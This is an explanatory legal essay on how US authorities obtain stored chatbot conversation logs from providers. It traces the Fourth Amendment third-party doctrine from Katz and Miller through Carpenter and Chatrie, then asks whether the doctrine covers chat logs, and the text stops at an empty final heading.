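# Government Access to Stored AI Chat Logs and the Third-Party Doctrine

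## What providers store and the legal tools for demanding it

Police, prosecutors and other authorities obtain stored records of people's conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These chat logs contain the user's prompts, the chatbot's replies, any files the user uploaded and related account data. The company that runs the chatbot, called the provider, keeps them on servers it controls (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, xAI for Grok). Investigators can therefore seek the logs from the provider without searching the user's phone.

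In US criminal cases, investigators usually get the text of chatbot conversations with a search warrant, which a judge must approve. No single rule requires a warrant in every setting. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but under the third-party doctrine people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily share with others. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether that doctrine covers chatbot histories. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 requires a warrant for much stored content, but Congress wrote its categories decades before chatbots existed, and lawyers still have to argue that chats fit them.

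Company policy and official habit also affect which legal tool the government uses. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January, OpenAI (2026) gives US law enforcement the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which commits it to much less. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) interprets federal practice so far as "get a warrant", because Homeland Security Investigations sought one for OpenAI and the FBI served one on xAI. Two cases are weak evidence of a policy, and Pfefferkorn concedes that the Homeland Security agent may simply have reused a template for email warrants. OpenAI (2026) has a separate process for demands from private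 litigants in civil lawsuits.

### What an account leaves on the server

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives a fair picture of what the company stores for a consumer account. It holds the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with prompts and any uploaded files, images, audio and video. For each visit, it records the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), date, time, browser and device, and it infers a rough location from the IP address. Users can also choose to share their precise GPS position or their phone's address book. The address book gives OpenAI details of people who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI also stores ChatGPT's replies. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that its responses to warrants include text and files entered into the service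 or produced by it.

Some of the record is text the user did not write. ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation to the next, and it stores some of them as "saved memories", short notes about the user that the user can delete separately from the chats. It also gives each conversation a title, which can be damaging on its own because it can prejudice a reader who has not seen the conversation. Doe (2026), a pseudonymous litigant, told a court that a ChatGPT user whom Doe accuses of harassment had sent a screenshot of his account showing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation".

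Providers also run software that flags chats for possible breaches of their rules, and they store the results. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for the chat for up to seven. An investigator who requests the records in the fourth year may therefore get the scores without the chat needed to check them.

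When a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to remove it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI also keeps "temporary chats" on its servers for up to 30 days. Both companies make exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

The stored record is also coming to include more kinds of data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises changes effective 8 July 2026, including new terms on connected apps, longer tasks that Claude carries out for the user, and identity checks. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, the new terms count whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service as part of the user's "inputs", and an identity check can leave behind an image of a government ID and a template of the user's face. So if a user lets Claude read a mailbox, an email that someone else wrote can end up in the chat log.

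A chat log is therefore a different kind of record from a list of web searches. A search history shows short queries and when they were typed, while a chat log has both sides of an exchange, in order, with the follow-up questions and often the user's reasons for asking. In the prosecution over the Lachman and Palisades fires in California, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes". Someone could type the same question into a search engine, but a search engine does not usually prompt the user to explain further. Pfefferkorn adds that chat logs become more comprehensive as models remember more, since memory is what makes the models useful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compares a single thread to a handwritten diary.

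*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 US cases in two years in which chats served as evidence, and that experts think chats reveal thought and intent with unusual clarity. But chats can also mislead investigators, because people ask chatbots hypothetical questions, draft fiction and look things up for friends, and the chatbot writes much of each log. The difference between chats and searches is also one of degree, since a few hundred search queries can reveal an illness or an affair.

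### Content and non-content records

The law divides all of this material into content, which is the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and non-content, which is information about the communication. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, a Stanford lecture, classifies an email's subject line and body as content and the rest of its header as non-content. In a chat account, prompts, replies and uploads are content, while the user's name, payment details, IP addresses and session times are non-content.

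Material generated by the provider's software is harder to classify. A conversation title does the same job as an email's subject line, so it ought to count as content, and a saved memory that records a user's diagnosis plainly conveys meaning. A safety score is less clear, because the company produces it for its own purposes, but a high score for violent threats reveals the gist of the chat. Anyone who drafts or answers a demand for "account records" has to decide whether such items are records or content.

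Most demands are for non-content records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content requests from governments between January and June 2026, along with 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content, 75 content and 10 emergency requests, while Anthropic reported 20 non-content and two content requests. OpenAI released data in 62 of its 75 content cases in that period (83%) but in only 146 of its 224 non-content cases (65%). One plausible reason is that a judge has normally reviewed a content demand before the company receives it. Non-content records such as an IP address and a login time may be enough to identify the person behind an anonymous account.

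### Subpoena, 2703(d) order and search warrant

The government relies mainly on three legal tools to demand records from providers. *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. § 2703), part of the Stored Communications Act, sets most of the thresholds for obtaining those records.

| Tool | Who issues it | What the government must show | What it usually reaches in a chat account |
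|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency with statutory power to do so, or a prosecutor acting for a grand jury or trial | Relevance to a lawful inquiry, with no advance check by a judge | Name, address, session times, IP address, length and type of service, means of payment |
| 2703(d) order | A judge | "Specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same, plus other non-content records, such as fuller usage logs |
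| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, on oath, and a particular description of what officers will search and seize | Prompts, replies and uploads, plus everything above |

A subpoena is the quickest of these because nobody outside the investigation has to approve it, and a judge becomes involved only if the recipient refuses or objects. A 2703(d) order needs a judge's approval, but the government has to show only that the records matter to the investigation, not that they will probably contain evidence of a crime. The text of the statute also allows the government to use an order, or even a subpoena, to get some stored content if it notifies the user first, which is one reason the warrant practice is less secure than it looks.

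A warrant requires the higher standard of probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to see a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in the place officers want to search. If a bicycle is stolen, the owner's feeling that a neighbour looks shifty is not probable cause to search the neighbour's garage, but an online advert showing the bicycle's serial number, photographed in front of that garage door, very likely is. The officer swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit, which the judge uses to decide whether to issue the warrant.

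The particularity requirement limits what officers may do once they have a warrant. If a warrant authorises a search of flat 3B for a stolen 50-inch television, officers may not search flat 3A, and they may not open the pill bottles in 3B, because a television would not fit inside one. The framers wrote the Fourth Amendment to rule out general warrants, which let officials search wherever they liked. A chat account has no rooms, so the warrant has to limit the search by naming an account, a span of dates and the kind of evidence the officers want. OpenAI tells agencies that a request must identify the account unambiguously and state a time period. Even these limits are imprecise, since a remark about a fraud can appear in the middle of a thread about a holiday.

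Section 2703 lets agencies carry out a warrant for chat logs without an officer present, unlike a search of a home. The agency serves the warrant on the company rather than the user, and the company's staff find the data and send it over. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies.

While preparing any of these demands, an agency can ask the provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and can extend that for another 90. The request needs no court order and does not by itself give the agency any information. It does pause deletion, so a chat the user erased last week may survive if the provider still had it when the request arrived.

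### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment secures people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts recognise a search when the government physically intrudes on a protected area to get information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second test grew out of *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case about a telephone call, and is the one that matters for records on a distant server. A search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means officers need a warrant, but the amendment does not restrict conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure.

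Lawyers disagree about how firmly the Fourth Amendment already covers chats. EFF treats the protection as existing law because courts have long protected private letters and emails. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, Perkins Coie's 2026 conference summary, describes a panel of privacy lawyers who argued for the same result but called the question open. The panel's description fits the record better. EFF's analogy with email is a good one, but no federal court had adopted it for chatbots by May 2026, so EFF is predicting what judges will do.

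The Fourth Amendment also binds only the government. When a provider's employee reads a conversation, or its software scans one, that is not a Fourth Amendment search unless the company is acting on the government's behalf. The company's contract with the user and any applicable statutes restrain it, but the contracts leave companies discretion. OpenAI's privacy policy, for example, allows it to share data with authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken its terms or the law.

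Congress can protect information by statute even when the Constitution does not. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for their bank's records, and in 1979 it took the same view of the numbers a person dials. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which contains the SCA. The Senate committee behind it worried that data held by an outside computer operator "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". A user can therefore have a legal right to a warrant even if the Fourth Amendment gives none, though Congress can repeal that right by ordinary legislation.

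### Access, disclosure and admissibility

Arguments about chat logs often confuse whether the government needs a warrant with whether the company may hand over a chat. The first depends on the Fourth Amendment and on the Stored Communications Act (SCA)'s rules for compelling a provider. The second depends on the SCA's separate rules on voluntary disclosure and on the company's own promises. For example, a provider that believes someone is about to die may be free to give police a conversation that they had no power to demand.

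The trial court decides whether a jury may read the chat, and answering either of the other questions does not settle this one. The SCA does not provide for suppression, the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence from a criminal trial, so if officers break the statute but not the Constitution, the chat may still be admitted. A valid warrant gives the prosecutor the text, but the defence can still object that a passage is irrelevant, unreliable or privileged.

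Police sometimes get chats from a suspect's device without going to the provider. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police seized a suspect's phone and said he gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. They found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. OpenAI's warrant policy did not apply because police read the chats on his phone.

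## How the third-party doctrine developed, from bank records to phone location

Chats are stored on a provider's server, so a user who claims Fourth Amendment protection for them has to overcome the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in 1970s cases about cheques and landline telephones. It has since refused twice to apply it to phone location records, first in 2018 and again on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. It has not overruled the older cases, so courts still have to work out which precedents govern each new kind of record.

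### The telephone booth and the sealed letter

For a long time, the Supreme Court looked mainly for physical trespass when deciding whether the government had conducted a search. In 1928, it held that a wiretap was not a search if agents never entered the suspect's property. The Court stopped relying on trespass alone in *Katz v. United States* (1967), which concerned a man who phoned betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. Without a warrant, FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the public telephone booth he used. An appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had entered the booth, but the Supreme Court reversed.

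Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". It does not cover what someone knowingly exposes to the public, even at home, but it may cover what he tries to keep private, even in a public place. The government argued that anyone could see the caller because the phone booth was partly glass. Stewart answered that the caller had closed the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen. He also considered how important public telephones had become in private life, and the Court later reasoned similarly about mobile phones.

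The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test takes its wording from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, and lawyers disagree about what it means. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, a "friend of the court" filing on the government's side in *Chatrie*, the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr (2026) argues that the test simply identifies the modern equivalents of breaking into a house or rifling through someone's papers. On that view, a judge should look for the closest physical analogy and disregard general feelings about privacy.

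Kerr traces the third-party doctrine to *Ex parte Jackson*, an 1878 case about the mail. The Court said that the Fourth Amendment protects sealed letters, but not newspapers and pamphlets that the sender leaves open to inspection. In 1966 the justices applied the same idea to people who confide in undercover agents, because the speaker chose to tell someone who was free to tell the police.

### Bank records and dialled numbers

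The bank case began in January 1973, when firefighters found an illegal 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a burning Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller rented. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of his two banks for every record of his accounts since October. A court clerk had issued the forms blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. The banks did not tell Miller. Their employees showed the agents microfilm and copied cheques, deposit slips and statements. Prosecutors used the cheques at trial to help prove a conspiracy.

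In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the papers were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed, and that banks are parties to their customers' transactions with their own stake in the paperwork. He also found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the original cheques, because cheques are commercial instruments, not confidential communications. Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business.

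Powell wrote in the ruling that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass information about his affairs to the government, even if he revealed it for a limited purpose and believed the bank would keep it confidential. Read literally, this means a company's promise of confidentiality offers no protection against a subpoena. But Powell did not decide how the rule would apply to privileged material, such as a client's communications with a lawyer, and he noted that the subpoenas were narrow and did not pry widely into intimate matters. He also contrasted cheques with confidential communications, which left later courts room to treat letters and emails differently.

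Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall dissented separately. Brennan relied on a California Supreme Court decision that had reached the opposite result on similar facts, under a state constitutional provision worded almost identically to the Fourth Amendment. The California court reasoned that nobody can take part in economic life without a bank account, so a customer's disclosures are "not entirely volitional", and that a person's bank records are "a virtual current biography". Forty-two years later, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted both points about mobile phones.

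*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended Powell's rule to telephone numbers. At the informal request of police, who had no warrant or court order, a telephone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers a caller dials but not the conversation. The evidence helped convict Smith of robbery, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to three. Following *Miller*, Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that callers voluntarily convey the numbers to the company and so give up any claim to keep them from the police. He thought it made no difference that the company used automatic equipment instead of human operators to connect calls.

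Under *Katz* and *Smith*, police need a warrant to record what a caller says, but the Fourth Amendment does not stop them from collecting the number he dials without one. This distinction closely resembles the one between content and non-content records, and it worked tolerably well while the non-content part was a short list of numbers.

### Email and the phone in a pocket

Email complicated the doctrine because providers store the messages themselves as well as the addresses. The leading case concerned Steven Warshak, whose company sold the herbal supplement Enzyte and whom prosecutors accused of defrauding its customers. The government made his internet provider, NuVox, hand over 27,000 emails without a warrant or notice to him, according to *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy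 group. Prosecutors relied on the Stored Communications Act to get the emails.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Warshak had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the emails held by his provider, NuVox. The government therefore needed a warrant to compel a commercial provider to turn over the contents of a customer's emails, and the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed officers to obtain them without one. NuVox possessed Warshak's emails just as Miller's banks possessed his cheques, so possession alone cannot decide these cases. One clear difference is that a bank is a party to its customer's transactions, while NuVox carried messages between Warshak and other people.

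The ruling binds only the federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, but its reasoning has spread. Kerr cites a 2025 decision about files in a Dropbox account from the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court. He takes the ordinary rule to be that people keep Fourth Amendment rights in the contents of files they store with an internet company.

Police may usually search what an arrested person is carrying, such as a handbag, without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to extend that power to the data on phones because phones hold "vast quantities of personal information." The case did not involve the third-party doctrine, but the Court also observed that phone users often do not know whether information is on the device or on a company's server, and that it generally makes little difference to them. If so, it is hard to treat remote storage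 as a decision to disclose information to the company.

### Seven days of cell-site records

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required the Court to address the third-party doctrine directly. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops ordered the wireless carrier of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, to produce seven days of his cell-site records, again without a warrant. A carrier creates such a record each time a phone connects to a cell site, so the records show roughly where the phone was and when. The government used them to argue that Carpenter was at the scene of a robbery when it happened.

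The government mainly argued that Carpenter had given this information to his carrier, as Miller had given his to the banks. The Supreme Court rejected this argument on two grounds, which the majority in *Chatrie* later used as its tests for setting the doctrine aside.

In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to cell-site records partly because they are so revealing. They can show a person's visits to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police can also use them to trace anyone's past movements, even if they did not suspect the person at the time. The majority saw "a world of difference" between these records and the limited information in *Miller* and *Smith*.

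The majority also concluded that users had not truly "shared" the records in the ordinary sense of the word. People can hardly live a modern life without a phone, and a phone that is on generates location data whatever its owner does. The majority therefore reasoned that a user does not, in any meaningful sense, volunteer a comprehensive record of his movements to the carrier.

*Carpenter* was a deliberately narrow ruling. It covered seven days or more of records, and the Court reserved the question of shorter periods. It also left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide what happens when police ask for every device near a crime scene. In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy called the implied six-day allowance arbitrary. Kerr describes *Carpenter* as "equilibrium adjustment", meaning that the Court changes its rules when technology greatly expands police power, to restore roughly the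 old balance. On that reading, the question for each new kind of record is how much power the police have gained.

### The robbery in Midlothian

*Chatrie* raised both questions that the Court had put off in *Carpenter*. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left on foot with $195,000. Police learned little from witnesses and camera footage except that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the devices inside a marked area at a given time. They served it on Google, which ran a service called Location History, and it covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

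Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users whose phones had been in the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine and received two hours of each person's movements, including those outside the circle. They then picked three, and Google supplied the names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential neighborhood right after it.

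Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because officers had reasonably relied on it. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

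The Supreme Court held that police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they acquire a person's Location History from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but for a different reason, and Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

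### How revealing Location History was

Kagan compared Google's records with the ones in *Carpenter* and found them the more intrusive.

| | Cell-site records (*Carpenter*) | Location History (*Chatrie*) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | About 20 metres |
| Frequency | 101 points a day on average | About 720 points a day, or one every two minutes |
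| Height | No estimate | An estimate that can show which floor a phone is on |
| Who consults the records | The carrier, since most users do not know they exist | Google, and also users who want to see where they have been |

People used Location History to remember a restaurant or check how far they had walked, and they could edit it, so Justice Kagan called it a "personal journal". In the passage that matters most for other kinds of data, the Supreme Court compared it in this respect to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The user also reasonably expects the government not to inspect them.

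Email was not at issue in the case, so this remark is not a holding, but it is still strong. The majority used email as the familiar example and argued from it to Location History, which makes little sense unless the Fourth Amendment protects email. A lower court would need a good reason to ignore five justices on the point.

The government focused mostly on a different argument, that two hours of data is too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even one trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, can expose someone. She also denied that the Fourth Amendment requires a minimum amount of information. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI recorded just 18 minutes of conversation in *Katz*. The police chose their two hours with hindsight from a database that covered everything,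 so the short window was convenient for them and hardly limited the search.

The government's lawyers conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated their argument, because officers cannot know in advance where the data will show a person went, and whether they conducted a search does not depend on what they find.

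Kerr supported the government on the result but agreed with Chatrie on this point. He had urged the justices to reject the mosaic theory, the idea that surveillance becomes a search only after enough of it has accumulated. He asked whether, if a week of records is a search, police could request six days and 23 hours and then do it again. Kagan made much the same objection to a six-hour limit, under which an officer might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

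### Whether users had "truly shared" it

Consent was the harder question. Every mobile phone generates cell-site records, but a Google user had to turn Location History on, and the government estimated that only about a third of account holders had done so. It argued that these people had chosen to share their movements and accepted the risk that Google would pass the data on.

Kerr made a more careful case for the same result. He started with what he saw as Chatrie's best argument, the "virtual private locker". Someone who rents a storage locker keeps Fourth Amendment rights in its contents, though the company owns the building, and Kerr accepted that online storage works the same way. But he thought the comparison requires users to control the contents, and Location History users had little control. Google's network made the records. Users could view them, delete them or switch the service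 off, but as far as he could tell they could not add records or change them. He admitted that the evidence was limited and that much depended on what Google meant when it said users could "edit" their history.

Kerr argued that *Carpenter* could not help Chatrie either. He reads that case as protecting people from having to accept total surveillance in order to take part in modern life, and he argued that nobody needed Location History for that. He also doubted that Location History had given police much new power. Richard Salgado, who had helped create Google's policy on geofence warrants, told him that the warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets".

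Kagan did not accept that users had made a real choice. Google prompted people to enable the service when they opened an account, and again when they set up an Android phone or a Google app. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not mention how often or how precisely Google would record their location, or that the government might get the data. She added that the government had almost certainly overstated how many people declined the service, because its figure seemed to include accounts in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal.

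Kagan also thought the government's test was unworkable. Its lawyer had suggested at oral argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had enabled the feature. She asked what would happen if a popular feature later fell out of use, or if nearly everyone in one age group used it and few others did. Under that test, neither users nor police could know in advance which services were protected.

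Her broadest objection was to judging phones "app-by-app, feature-by-feature". Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some act beyond switching it on. Sending an email, uploading a photo or adding a calendar entry puts private material on a company's servers, and all of that material would lose protection if opting in were enough to forfeit it. The Supreme Court concluded that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

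That reply works better against the government than against Kerr. He would still protect emails and photos, treating them like the contents of a locker, so his theory does not lead to the result Kagan feared. But he doubts that a user has the same claim to a record the company's own software produces. The majority answered that users treat the record as theirs, but it did not closely examine how much control they had. The disagreement will matter again for chat logs because the provider's model writes half of each conversation.

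### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch would have decided the case without the *Katz* test, which he said has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. He also rejected the third-party doctrine and doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records that banks, pharmacists, doctors and technology companies hold for them. He asked the more literal question of whether the government had searched one of Chatrie's "papers" or "effects."

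Gorsuch classed Chatrie's data as "effects", a word that in the founding period covered most kinds of personal property. Google's agreement with Chatrie called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Virginia's computer crime law defines computer data as property, and Gorsuch found similar statutes in Texas, Georgia and elsewhere. Google's right to use the data for some purposes did not change his view, since a driver who gives his keys to a valet still owns the car. On this theory, the government searched Chatrie's effects when it made Google look through them, and again when officers examined the results.

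The theory avoids the question of whether someone has "truly shared" a record, but it makes protection depend heavily on contracts and state law, which vary. Kerr objects that a private contract can neither create nor extinguish Fourth Amendment rights, and that legislatures do not settle them either. Kagan took a middle position, in which property law often helps to show what people reasonably expect but does not control the answer. Gorsuch suspected that the majority was closer to his view than it admitted, because its phrase about data a user understands "as his own" sounds like property. A defendant whose contract gives him the right to delete and export his data can now argue both that the data is his property and that he reasonably expects it to stay private.

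### Alito's dissent

Alito first objected to deciding the case at all, because he thought the trial judge's good-faith ruling would stand whatever the Court said about searches. Thomas joined only that part.

In a part of his dissent on the merits that no other justice joined, Alito imagined that Chatrie had a contract with a travel agency. The agency would recommend places to visit and, in return, keep a detailed record of his travels, which it would use to develop its business and to advertise. Alito argued that if a grand jury had subpoenaed that record in the nineteenth century, Chatrie could not have objected, because the law did not regard an order to produce documents as a search. Kagan answered that the Court had already rejected this argument in *Carpenter*, so the example persuades only readers willing to reconsider that case.

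Alito's comparison with *Miller*, which Barrett did join, is harder to dismiss. Miller's bank was a party to the transactions and kept the records for its own purposes. Google, too, was "no neutral custodian", because it used location data for purposes such as targeted advertising and told users that it might share their information with law enforcement. Kagan acknowledged that Google used the records itself but replied that users consulted them as well. Bank customers also read their statements, so this does not fully answer the objection. Her stronger argument is the difference in scale between a series of cheques and a location recorded every two minutes.

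Alito also distinguished *Carpenter* because this geofence centred on a credit union, a public place. Kagan pointed out that the geofence also covered the church next door, and that the second-stage data showed people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. In a brief separate opinion, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but read the precedents to mean that the Fourth Amendment did not protect records of where Chatrie went in public once he had chosen to reveal them to Google.

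### What the Court left undecided

A search is unconstitutional only if it is unreasonable, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have found the last two stages of the warrant invalid because it let officers choose whose data to examine. The Court had also declined to consider whether the evidence was admissible, so the good-faith question also goes back to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence excluded at "virtually zero".

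The Court did not say how the doctrine applies to records other than location. Kagan stated the holding in terms of location information and distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them. But her reasons for rejecting the opt-in argument apply to ordinary phone use in general. Gorsuch asked whether she meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. Alito considers Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments squarely within the doctrine, but he predicted that the limit to location would soon fade.

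Payment records show how hard it is to decide what should require a warrant. Alito noted that a debit card may be about as indispensable as a phone, and that a modern bank statement can reveal which clinics customers visit and which political and religious groups they donate to. Under Kagan's two tests, such records look much like Location History. But *Miller* directly covers bank records, and only the Supreme Court can overrule it, so for now the government can still get them without a warrant.

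## Whether the third-party doctrine covers conversations with a chatbot

No appellate court is known to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects the chat logs a provider stores. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling, and none had surfaced by early December. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) told defence lawyers in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, two weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, that neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had settled the question.

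In the known cases, investigators got warrants, so judges did not have to decide whether they needed them. In June 2026, for example, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a defendant in a securities-fraud case, *United States v. Kim*. The question will probably come up when a defendant challenges a warrant as defective and prosecutors respond that police never needed one, as the government argued in *Chatrie*. For now, lawyers can only predict the answer from cases about email, bank records and phone location.

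### Why a chat log resembles email

A chat log arguably belongs with the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that Justice Kagan treated in *Chatrie* as the user's own, since the user writes half of it and can return to reread or continue it. EFF (2025) argues that people have the same expectation of privacy whether they draft an email, edit an online document or ask a chatbot a question. Suarez and Mieczkowski call a chat log the purest example of what Kagan was describing.

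They also warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because the case was about location. They would start with *Warshak*, where the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for emails stored with a provider, and use *Chatrie* to answer the claim that users give up their privacy by sharing text with a company. That order makes sense because *Warshak* is a holding about written content. It binds federal courts in only four states, but Kagan's remark about email makes it harder for other courts to reject.

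The revealing nature of chat logs also favors Fourth Amendment protection. In *Carpenter*, the Court worried that police could infer someone's religion, politics or love life from where his phone had been. A chat log may contain such details explicitly. It may name an illness that a trip to a clinic would only suggest, and describe the user's fears about it. The Perkins Coie panel added that police can read back through a log as far as the provider's retention rules allow, much as they can with location records.

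A chat log is a less complete record of a person's life than phone location records, which favours the government. A phone generates location records whatever its owner does, but a chat log contains only what the user decided to type. This difference probably does not matter much, because everything the FBI recorded in *Katz* was also something the caller had decided to say.

The test of whether the user "truly shared" the record is harder to apply. Kagan wrote that Location History users had not shared their data in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it". People who type a prompt usually do not want OpenAI's staff to read it, but they do want the company's software to use it to produce an answer. A prosecutor could cite the word "use" to argue that they shared the prompt. But Google's software also used people's location data to give them commute times and recommendations,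 and the Supreme Court still held that they had not shared it. On the better reading, users do not lose protection by letting a company's software process their information to provide a service.

### Phones and laptops

Kagan's broadest statement was that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Asking a chatbot a question on a phone is now ordinary. Pfefferkorn notes that more than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's services every week. But Kagan's sentence literally covers only phone users, and many people type their chats on a laptop. It also builds on *Carpenter*, where the Court called phones and their services indispensable to modern life. A judge could confine the ruling on the ground that hardly anyone carries a laptop everywhere.

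That reading would produce odd results when someone starts a chat on a phone and finishes it on a laptop. The provider keeps a single log, but police would need a warrant for only the first half. Kagan's examples of opting in (Gmail, Google Photos and Google Calendar) also work on a computer, and she noted that Location History tracked devices other than phones. Her point that users regard this material as their own does not depend on the device, and neither does *Warshak*. A laptop user can therefore make the case for protection without the sentence about phones.

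### The provider as recipient

The best argument against protection is that a chatbot company receives its users' messages itself, while an email provider carries messages between its customer and other people. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own system generates the reply, and the company may use the exchange to train later models. That makes OpenAI look more like the recipient of a letter than like the post office, and the Fourth Amendment does not stop a recipient from giving a letter to the police.

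*Miller* supports applying the third-party doctrine to chatbot conversations, because the bank there was a party to its customers' transactions, as Justice Alito stressed in *Chatrie*. A chatbot provider is arguably more involved than a bank, since its model produces half the record. Users cannot easily object that they were dealing only with a machine, because in *Smith* the Court treated the telephone company's automatic equipment as no different from a human operator.

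But Kagan's list also includes documents and calendars, which people often show to no one. Someone who keeps a diary in an online document sends it only to the company that stores it. Location History also went only to Google, which used it to improve its apps and target advertising. Chatrie would have lost if data had to be sent to someone besides the company to be protected.

Pfefferkorn answers differently, pointing out that courts have accepted exchanges of data between browsers and website servers as "electronic communications" for over 20 years. Because she is writing about federal privacy statutes, this shows only that a person can communicate with a machine in the legal sense, not that the Constitution protects the communication.

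Kerr distinguishes files in a "virtual private locker", which the Fourth Amendment protects, from messages sent to a third party, which it generally does not protect. A chat has features of both. The user decides what the prompts and uploads contain, which is the control that Kerr found missing in Location History, but also sends them to the company's system for an answer. The replies look more like location records, because the company's software generates them.

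A court that followed Kerr might therefore protect the prompts but not the replies. This would work poorly because a reply usually repeats or implies the question, so police who read the replies would learn most of what the user asked. The *Chatrie* majority also did not require users to have created the record themselves.

### The informant cases

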